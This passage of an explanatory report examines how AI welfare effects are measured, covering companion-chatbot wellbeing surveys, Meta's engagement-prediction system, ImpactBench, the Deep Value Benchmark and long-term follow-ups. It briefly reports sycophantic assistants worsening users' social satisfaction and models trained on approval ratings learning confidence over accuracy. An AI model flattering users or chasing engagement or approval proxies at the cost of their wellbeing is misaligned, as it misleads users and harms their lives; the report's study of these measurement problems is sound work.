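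That is far weaker than the −0.47 from the first survey, although the two figures describe different aspects of use. The contrast fits the idea that many companion users were already doing badly. But half of the participants had been on the platform for more than a year when the longer study began. If the platform had already harmed them, adjusting for their earlier wellbeing would have removed that harm from the estimate.

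Zhang and colleagues conclude that less time with other people mainly explains why heavy users had lower wellbeing. But by their own figures, it seems to explain less than a third of the association. At the second survey, one standard deviation more intensity was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and one standard deviation more of that time was associated with wellbeing about 0.14 higher. Multiplying the two gives a difference of about 0.024 in wellbeing. The association that remained after accounting for time with people was 0.06, more than twice as large. This remaining association wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but that doesn't show it is zero.

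The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey. Someone who became depressed during the year might have withdrawn from friends and turned to a chatbot, which would produce the same pattern even if the chatbot did no harm.

The results give reason to doubt that return visits are a sign of success. Among people who answered both surveys, those whose initial use was one standard deviation more intense had nearly twice the odds of still using a chatbot a year later. Those who were still heavy users at that point tended to report lower wellbeing. However, only 37% of the original participants answered the second survey, and the heaviest users were less likely to answer it, so the estimates may not describe them well.

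### How a correlation of zero can hide an effect

Much of the difference between the Claude and Character.AI results probably comes from what people use the products for. An hour spent fixing a spreadsheet with Claude may let someone finish work early, while an hour with a chatbot girlfriend may replace time with friends. Purpose can't explain all of the difference, though, because the mostly work-focused ChatGPT users studied by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely when they stopped using AI.

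Anthropic had records of minutes spent, but Zhang and colleagues relied on people's own accounts of how big a part of their lives chatting was. Someone who feels low might describe the same hour of chatting as a bigger part of their life than someone cheerful would, which could make heavy use look worse for wellbeing than it is.

Reverse causation can also hide a real effect. Suppose each extra ten minutes a day with the assistant makes people 0.5 units better off, but people who use it for ten minutes more started out 0.5 units worse off. Light and heavy users will then report the same wellbeing, and the correlation will be zero even though the assistant is helping.

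Anthropic partly addressed this by comparing changes in use with changes in wellbeing over six months, which removes lasting differences between people. It mostly found no relationship between these changes either. But losing a job, for example, could increase someone's use and lower their wellbeing in the same month, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of use.

Anthropic also warned that its averages could hide opposite effects in different people. Men who had a larger share of emotional support conversations rated their capabilities lower, while women showed no clear pattern. The difference between men and women wasn't statistically significant, so this is only tentative evidence.

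An invented example shows how far an average can mislead. Half of an assistant's users turn to it for work and half turn to it instead of friends. In each group, half the people use it for 10 minutes a day and half for 30. Suppose, unlike in the surveys, that the differences in welfare are entirely due to use:

| Users | Welfare at 10 minutes | Welfare at 30 minutes | Effect of each extra minute |
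|---|---|---|---|
| Use it for work | 6 | 7 | +0.05 |
| Use it instead of friends | 6 | 5 | −0.05 |
| Average | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Across all users, the correlation between minutes and welfare is exactly zero. If an update adds the same number of minutes for everyone, minutes should get a weight of zero, because the gains and losses cancel. But few updates affect everyone equally. If three quarters of the extra minutes come from people who are avoiding their friends, the weight should be

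0.25 × 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.05 = −0.025

Separate weights for the two groups would work better, but the Character.AI study found that asking people why they use a chatbot may not sort them correctly. The same cancellation can occur within one person if the first ten minutes are useful and they later regret the next twenty.

The near-zero correlations among Claude users therefore justify neither rewarding nor penalising minutes. Without evidence about whose use an update would increase, an evaluator should give minutes a weight close to zero. On a companion service, a small negative weight seems reasonable, because the observational evidence and most of the longer trials show little sign that more chatting makes people better off.

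### Predicting engagement before anyone uses the model

Engagement is slow to measure, so companies also look for proxies for it. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that predicts the results of A/B tests on an assistant. Each test takes seven days, and the company can test only a few of the versions its teams would like to compare.

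The team trained a classifier on past conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. To judge a candidate version, they have it reply to 4,832 fixed prompts taken from earlier conversations. The classifier scores the replies, and the team compares the average with the current version's score. A calibration step then converts the difference into a prediction of how much engagement would change in a seven-day test.

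Li and colleagues checked the system on 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests that ran after they had fixed the calibration. They used F1, which is high only if most of the changes a system predicts are real and it catches most of the real ones. The full system scored 81.1%, against 34.3% for the classifier alone. The full system never predicted a significant change in the wrong direction, while the classifier alone did so 31 times. The team made every prediction before the test began but chose some of the analysis after seeing the results, so another trial with an analysis plan fixed in advance would be stronger evidence.

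The classifier's 31 mistakes show how easily a proxy can fail, even when the goal is only engagement. A version whose replies seemed likely to bring people back within six hours could still reduce engagement over a week. The classifier may be partly at fault, since it might have misjudged replies unlike those it was trained on. The team did not separately test whether six-hour returns were a good measure to predict, and they warn that choosing a poor measure would give "a precise score for the wrong construct".

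The same warning applies to welfare. A classifier's score stands in for whether users return within six hours, which stands in for engagement over a week, which in turn stands in for how users' lives go. Meta's A/B tests checked how well the system as a whole predicts engagement, but not whether engagement tracks how users' lives go.

A score that correlates with engagement may not correlate with welfare, even if engagement does. If both correlations are 0.6, the correlation between the score and welfare can be anything from −0.28 to 1. It can be negative because the score may reflect the part of engagement that is unrelated to welfare or goes with lower welfare.

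Predicting engagement more accurately doesn't show whether it raises or lowers welfare. Suppose the system predicts that a version will raise weekly engagement by 2%, and the evaluator thinks each extra percent could change welfare by anything from −0.1 to +0.1 units. The effect on welfare is then between −0.2 and +0.2 units, even if the 2% is exactly right. If more engagement lowers welfare, choosing versions with a more accurate system will select harmful ones more reliably.

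Meta uses the predictions to choose among versions saved during training and to adjust the assistant's standing instructions. It still uses randomised tests to decide what to launch, but the tests that the system predicts also measure engagement. Meta could begin to check whether engagement tracks wellbeing by sending some users in each A/B test a wellbeing questionnaire a month later. Li and colleagues drew on 27 experiments, more than the 18 trials that Lassere and colleagues used to examine blood pressure as a proxy for strokes. However, questionnaire answers after a month would be much less certain than a count of strokes.

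### Questionnaires are proxies too

Every study of engagement described here measured welfare by asking people about their own lives. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may misremember, report selectively or interpret the same question differently.

Mood is the easiest influence on reported wellbeing to deal with. A person may rate their whole life lower after a bad night's sleep, but in a large randomised trial bad nights should be about equally common in both groups. Without randomisation, mood can create a false pattern. If a questionnaire appears when people open an app, and some people open it mainly when they feel low, their answers will understate their usual wellbeing.

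Adaptation is harder to correct because it can hide a lasting change. Suppose a man gradually stops seeing his friends and talks to a chatbot instead. He feels worse for two months, then gets used to it and rates his life as highly as before. His rating no longer reflects the loss of his friends, though a hedonist might say he has recovered.

People's standards can also change. In Anthropic's interviews about skills, 15% of participants said at least one of their skills had got worse, but they didn't rate their overall capabilities significantly lower than other participants rated theirs. Anthropic suggests that people may be starting to count the AI's abilities as their own. Of the descriptions people gave of new skills, 69% involved relying on AI.

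A programmer might solve eight out of ten problems alone in March, then by September solve only six alone but all ten with Claude. Asked on a questionnaire how capable she is, she could honestly report an improvement or a decline. An evaluator who cares about what she gets done would want the first answer, while one who worries about her depending on a subscription would want the second. Separate questions about her output and her dependence would help, as would a test of her skills, which Anthropic did not include.

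Standards can also rise. Someone who watches an AI write a decent report in seconds may start to think less of their own writing, even though it hasn't got worse. The fall from 4.21 to 4.12 could therefore have happened without anyone becoming less able. One way to check is to ask people in September to rate their March abilities again. If someone who gave herself a 4 in March now says she was a 3, her standards have probably risen, though she may also be misremembering.

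A randomised trial doesn't remove this problem if the assistant itself changes people's standards. Such a change may explain why users of a sycophantic AI became less satisfied with their social lives in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. To find out whether the friendships themselves got worse, an evaluator would need evidence besides the user's rating, such as the friends' own accounts.

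## Benchmarks that score how models treat users

Questionnaires take weeks and need willing respondents, so developers also want to judge a model before anyone uses it. Most benchmarks test what a model can do, such as solve a math problem. A newer kind scores how a model behaves towards the user, such as whether it flatters them or encourages them to see friends.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a broad benchmark of this kind, built by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities. They drew its 809 tests of behaviour, or *metrics*, from 26 smaller benchmarks and used them to score ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations.

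### From an expert's concern to a score

A teacher might worry that students let assistants make decisions for them. To turn this worry into a benchmark, the teacher submits a definition of it, evidence that it matters, and examples of good and bad replies. A language model uses the submission to draft metrics, each based on a behaviour that a reader could spot in a transcript, and the project's experts revise them. The current set has 460 desirable behaviours and 349 undesirable ones.

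A language model then writes three scenarios for each metric, each with a version for a teenager and one for an adult. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the assistant to choose. Another language model plays the learner. It presses for a direct answer and might stress in its third message that the enrolment deadline is close. After six turns, an LLM judge reads the transcript and decides whether the assistant invited the learner to weigh the courses against their own interests. The assistant passes if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided an undesirable one, and the researchers average the passes into a score.

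Each step relies on a belief:

| Step | What it produces | The belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a concern | A topic such as independent judgment | Experts know what matters for users |
| Define a metric | A behaviour visible in a transcript | The behaviour makes users better or worse off |
| Simulate a conversation | Six turns of dialogue | Real users would get similar replies |
| Judge the transcript | A pass or a fail | The judge recognises the behaviour as an expert would |
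| Average the results | A score for each model | The weights match how much each behaviour matters |

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations and avoided the undesirable behaviour in 53.1%. The models did worst on learning and skills, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%.

The simulated user, unlike most real users, has instructions to draw out a failure, so these figures don't mean that models mistreat people in almost half of ordinary conversations. Putting every model under the same pressure makes the comparison fairer, but the model that best resists a determined tester may not serve ordinary users best.

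### What agreement with experts shows

To check the judge, the researchers had outside experts review a sample of conversations. The experts' majority view matched the judge's verdict in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so the researchers also report *Cohen's κ* (kappa), which corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The reported κ of 0.667 implies that chance agreement was about 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. Correcting for chance matters most when a behaviour is rare. If only 5% of conversations contained it, a judge that always answered "absent" would be right 95% of the time but have a κ of zero.

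A judge that gets one verdict in six wrong can still rank models correctly. If its errors are random and equally likely for passes and failures, two models with true pass rates of 70% and 40% would appear to have rates of about 63% and 43%. The gap would shrink by a third, but the better model would still come first if there were enough conversations. Errors that favour one model are more dangerous. If the judge were lenient towards polished replies, a model could rise in the ranking by improving its prose, so evaluators should also check the judge's agreement with experts separately for each model.

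Close agreement between the experts and the judge is evidence that the judge can recognise the behaviour, but not that the behaviour helps the user. They could agree in every case that an assistant had refused to pick a course for the learner, even if the learner would have been better off with a recommendation.

### The step from behaviour to welfare

The MIT Media Lab says on its project page that existing benchmarks of this kind "all plausibly relate to human flourishing". The claim has some support, because contributors to ImpactBench are asked for published research or other evidence. For instance, research suggests that students who rely on AI without guidance learn less, and that systems that prompt them to reason can strengthen their judgment. ImpactBench therefore counts it as harmful to complete a student's task without any instruction.

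The same behaviour can affect someone else differently. An adult who needs a cover letter by noon may gain nothing from a lesson in writing one. Even advice that seems good may not help. Anderson and colleagues cite an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it. A judge that read only the transcripts could still have rated that advice highly.

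Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite a review of 445 language model benchmarks that found only 16% included any statistical testing. But the ImpactBench team reran the judge to see whether its verdicts were stable, had people rate how realistic the simulated users were, and tested how much the rankings depended on the weights.

None of those checks involved following real users to see how they fared. The researchers acknowledge that evaluators must ultimately relate a model's behaviour to "validated human outcomes", but none of the studies described here has done this for any wellbeing benchmark. The Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, goes further, saying we lack any "rigorous, credible way of evaluating what AI does to us". That is a fair description of the benchmarks, but it overlooks the randomised trials.

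Comparing the current users of the ten models wouldn't show whether higher scores mean better welfare, because people choose their assistants and each model's users may already differ. Validating a benchmark score, like validating blood pressure as a measure of health, requires randomised comparisons. People would be randomly assigned to versions of a model with different scores, and their welfare would then be compared.

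### How the weights change the ranking

The results reported by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues help explain why ImpactBench's rankings shifted with the weights. The best and worst models were 38.6 percentage points apart on avoiding undesirable behaviour but only 15.9 points apart on showing desirable behaviour, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

In this invented example, the differences between the two models are within those ranges:

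| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Showed desirable behaviour | 75% | 61% |
| Avoided undesirable behaviour | 45% | 61% |
| Average if each row above counts for half | 60% | 61% |
| Average if all 809 metrics count equally | 62% | 61% |

The two ways of averaging put different models first, though both look neutral. Counting every metric equally favours P because ImpactBench happens to have more metrics for desirable behaviour. P comes first only if a point of desirable behaviour is worth at least 1.14 times as much as a point of avoided harm. An evaluator who thinks avoiding harm matters three times as much as desirable behaviour should clearly prefer Q.

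The number of metrics on a topic also depends partly on what researchers have chosen to study. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks overlapped a good deal and mostly focused on mental and emotional wellbeing. If three of those benchmarks test for excessive praise in slightly different words, an average over all metrics counts it three times.

A better weight would depend on how often a situation arises and how much the model's behaviour matters in it. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a suicidal user, and a bad reply lowers welfare by 1,000 units on average. Suppose also that one conversation in 20 involves a student's essay, and writing it for them lowers welfare by 1 unit. If a model always failed at both, the average loss per conversation would be 0.1 units from the first and 0.05 from the second, so the first metric should get twice the weight. If only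 one conversation in 100,000 involved a suicidal user, the first metric should get a fifth of the second's weight. Researchers can't get these frequencies from simulated conversations, because they choose how many of each kind to run, but a company could estimate them from its logs.

The team also publishes an "AI Nutrition Label", which the MIT Media Lab describes as a standardised summary of how each model behaves towards its users. A parent choosing an assistant for a teenager is more likely to read a label than 809 results. But the parent may care most about learning, where the models did worst, and an overall score reflects someone else's judgement of how much each area matters.

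### Guessing what a user values

An assistant could try to infer each user's values from their choices instead of applying an expert's idea of what is good for people. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this when a value and a superficial preference would lead to the same choices.

They give the example of a patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to practise family medicine. An assistant that has understood the patient would recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that has noticed only the doctors' specialty would recommend another family doctor, even one who explains little.

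The benchmark recreates this situation with choices between AI agents. A model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, who always prefers, say, a formal agent that avoids harming people to an informal agent that treats people fairly, so avoiding harm and formality always go together. The researchers then separate the two and ask the model whether the same user would prefer an informal agent that avoids harm or a formal one that is fair. The *deep value generalisation rate* is the share of answers that follow the value instead of the style.

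Across nine models, the rate was 0.30, and every model fell below the 0.50 that guessing would give. The number of examples made almost no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, apparently because they often focused on the surface features. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the rate only to 0.33.

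The result doesn't quite show that the models were wrong, because the examples fit both explanations equally well, and a user who always chose formal agents might really care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that real preferences are seldom so perfectly entangled. When they told people which value a user held, 91% of the people's predictions followed it. This shows that the questions make sense, but the 91% can't be compared with 0.30 because those people didn't have to infer the value from examples. The models tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are well behind today's best.

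Still, the findings are a warning about learning values from approval ratings. Suppose users approve of accurate answers, and nearly all the accurate answers they have seen were also confident. A model trained on their ratings could learn to be confident, and more ratings of the same kind wouldn't correct it. The developer would need to include answers that are accurate but tentative and answers that are confident but wrong, and make sure the raters can tell which are accurate.

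### Whether quality scores track satisfaction

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 388 people who use AI chat assistants. Average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.80 for Claude and 3.78 for both ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The researchers describe satisfaction as nearly equal despite large differences in the models' benchmark performance. Their results cast doubt on many evaluators' assumption that a model with better benchmark scores will also please its users more.

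The data don't fully support that conclusion. Only 45 people rated Claude, which leaves a 95% confidence interval from 3.50 to 4.10, so the study could easily have missed a real difference of a few tenths of a point. The researchers recruited mostly through Reddit and professional networks. They also compared the assistants' ratings with each other, not with benchmark scores.

The survey is more informative about what else affects satisfaction. People who had started with ChatGPT rated it 4.16, while those who had come to it after another assistant rated it 2.82, a larger gap than the one between the best- and worst-rated assistants in the survey. When asked about their frustrations, 22% of respondents mentioned invented facts and only 3% mentioned sycophancy, as we would expect if people seldom notice flattery or seldom mind it.

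Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, made a more direct comparison. They studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Their larger dataset has 6,589 searches by about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who rated their satisfaction with the overview from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared several kinds of automatic score with the ratings on a test set of 1,318 searches:

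| Type of score | Correlation with users' satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Whether the overview is faithful to its sources | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Whether it is relevant to the question | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| A language model's direct prediction of satisfaction | 0.35 |
| The researchers' method, which also uses clicks, reading time and later searches | 0.46 |

Even the best of these accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in satisfaction. The behaviour that improved the prediction is also hard to interpret. Someone who spends a long time on a page they clicked may be looking for what the overview left out, or the overview may have made them curious about something else. The researchers therefore had a language model interpret each action in its context before it predicted a rating.

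Some of the correlations may be low because one person's rating of one search also depends on mood and expectations. And if almost every overview were faithful, faithfulness could explain little of the variation in ratings. Scores averaged over thousands of searches might track satisfaction better. Wang and colleagues conclude that scores based on the system's output do not capture the user's view well.

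But the user's view can be a worse guide than the score. A searcher usually can't tell when an overview misreports its source, so an unfaithful overview can satisfy them as much as a faithful one. If the question was about combining two medicines, the faithfulness score would reflect a danger that the satisfaction rating would not. So the score's near-zero correlation with satisfaction is no reason to give it a low weight. An evaluator who adjusted a quality score until it matched satisfaction could remove the information that users couldn't supply themselves.

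### Asking users later

Nobody can tell whether a benchmark's metrics matter to people's lives without eventually asking those people. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should train and evaluate models on what happens over months and years as well as on immediate preferences. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual loss of expertise. Ratings from the first month would probably have shown only the gains.

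Anderson and colleagues propose benchmarks that test whether repeated conversations increase regret, entrench a belief or deepen reliance on the assistant. They would rerun them after each major update. The voluntary follow-ups they recommend would supply the real outcomes. In training, a developer could then prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret, which they consider the most expensive option. A cheaper option is to train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation, but developers would first need known outcomes to train it on.

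One drawback of follow-ups is the loss of privacy. A company that wants to know which reply led to a regretted divorce must keep a record linking a named person, an intimate conversation and an answer given weeks later. An evaluator who is only comparing two versions of a model needs much less data. If the company assigns versions at random, it can keep each person's version and answer and discard the conversation. Follow-ups are therefore easier to justify for evaluation than for training.

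Time is another obstacle. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o came roughly every two to three months, so the results of a three-month follow-up might arrive after the company had replaced the version being studied. Denton and colleagues add that diaries and repeated surveys are hard to run at scale, and that it's hard to trace a change in someone's life to a particular behaviour of a model. Randomisation makes the cause easier to trace but doesn't shorten the follow-up.

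The third drawback is that many participants drop out. In both the Claude and the Character.AI studies, fewer than four in ten answered the second survey. Suppose 1,000 people use each of two versions, and version A leads 200 of them to regret a decision while version B leads 300 to. If 40% of users reply whether or not they have regrets, the survey correctly shows regret rates of 20% and 30%. But if people who regret a decision made with B tend to delete the app, and only 20% of them reply, B's rate appears to be 60 out of 340, or about 18%, and the worse version looks better. If regretful users of both versions were equally reluctant to reply, both rates would be too low, but A would still look better. Evaluators should therefore worry most about differences between versions in who replies.

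Anderson and colleagues answer such objections by arguing that engagement and retention already shape users' lives over the long run, and that nobody audits these effects. This is a good reason to collect some outcome data, but a badly biased survey could be worse than none if it gave a company false confidence.

Companies could also choose a "long-term" measure that suits them. Denton and colleagues describe how companies with recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, moved from counting clicks to pursuing "long-term value". The companies mostly measured this by whether people kept using the platform. An AI developer could do the same and still learn little about whether people regretted their decisions or could manage without the assistant.

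Follow-ups would be more useful if evaluators used them to test behaviours as well as versions. In the course example, a company could randomly assign learners to an assistant that recommends a course or one that helps them weigh the options, then ask at the end of term whether they regret their choice. It would need about 2,600 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 17% in the share who regret their choice. If 28% of people replied, as in the Claude study, it would have to enrol about 9,400 learners per group. Evaluators could use the result to weight one of the 809 metrics based on what happened to real users, and apply that weight to later models as long as learners responded to them in much the same way.
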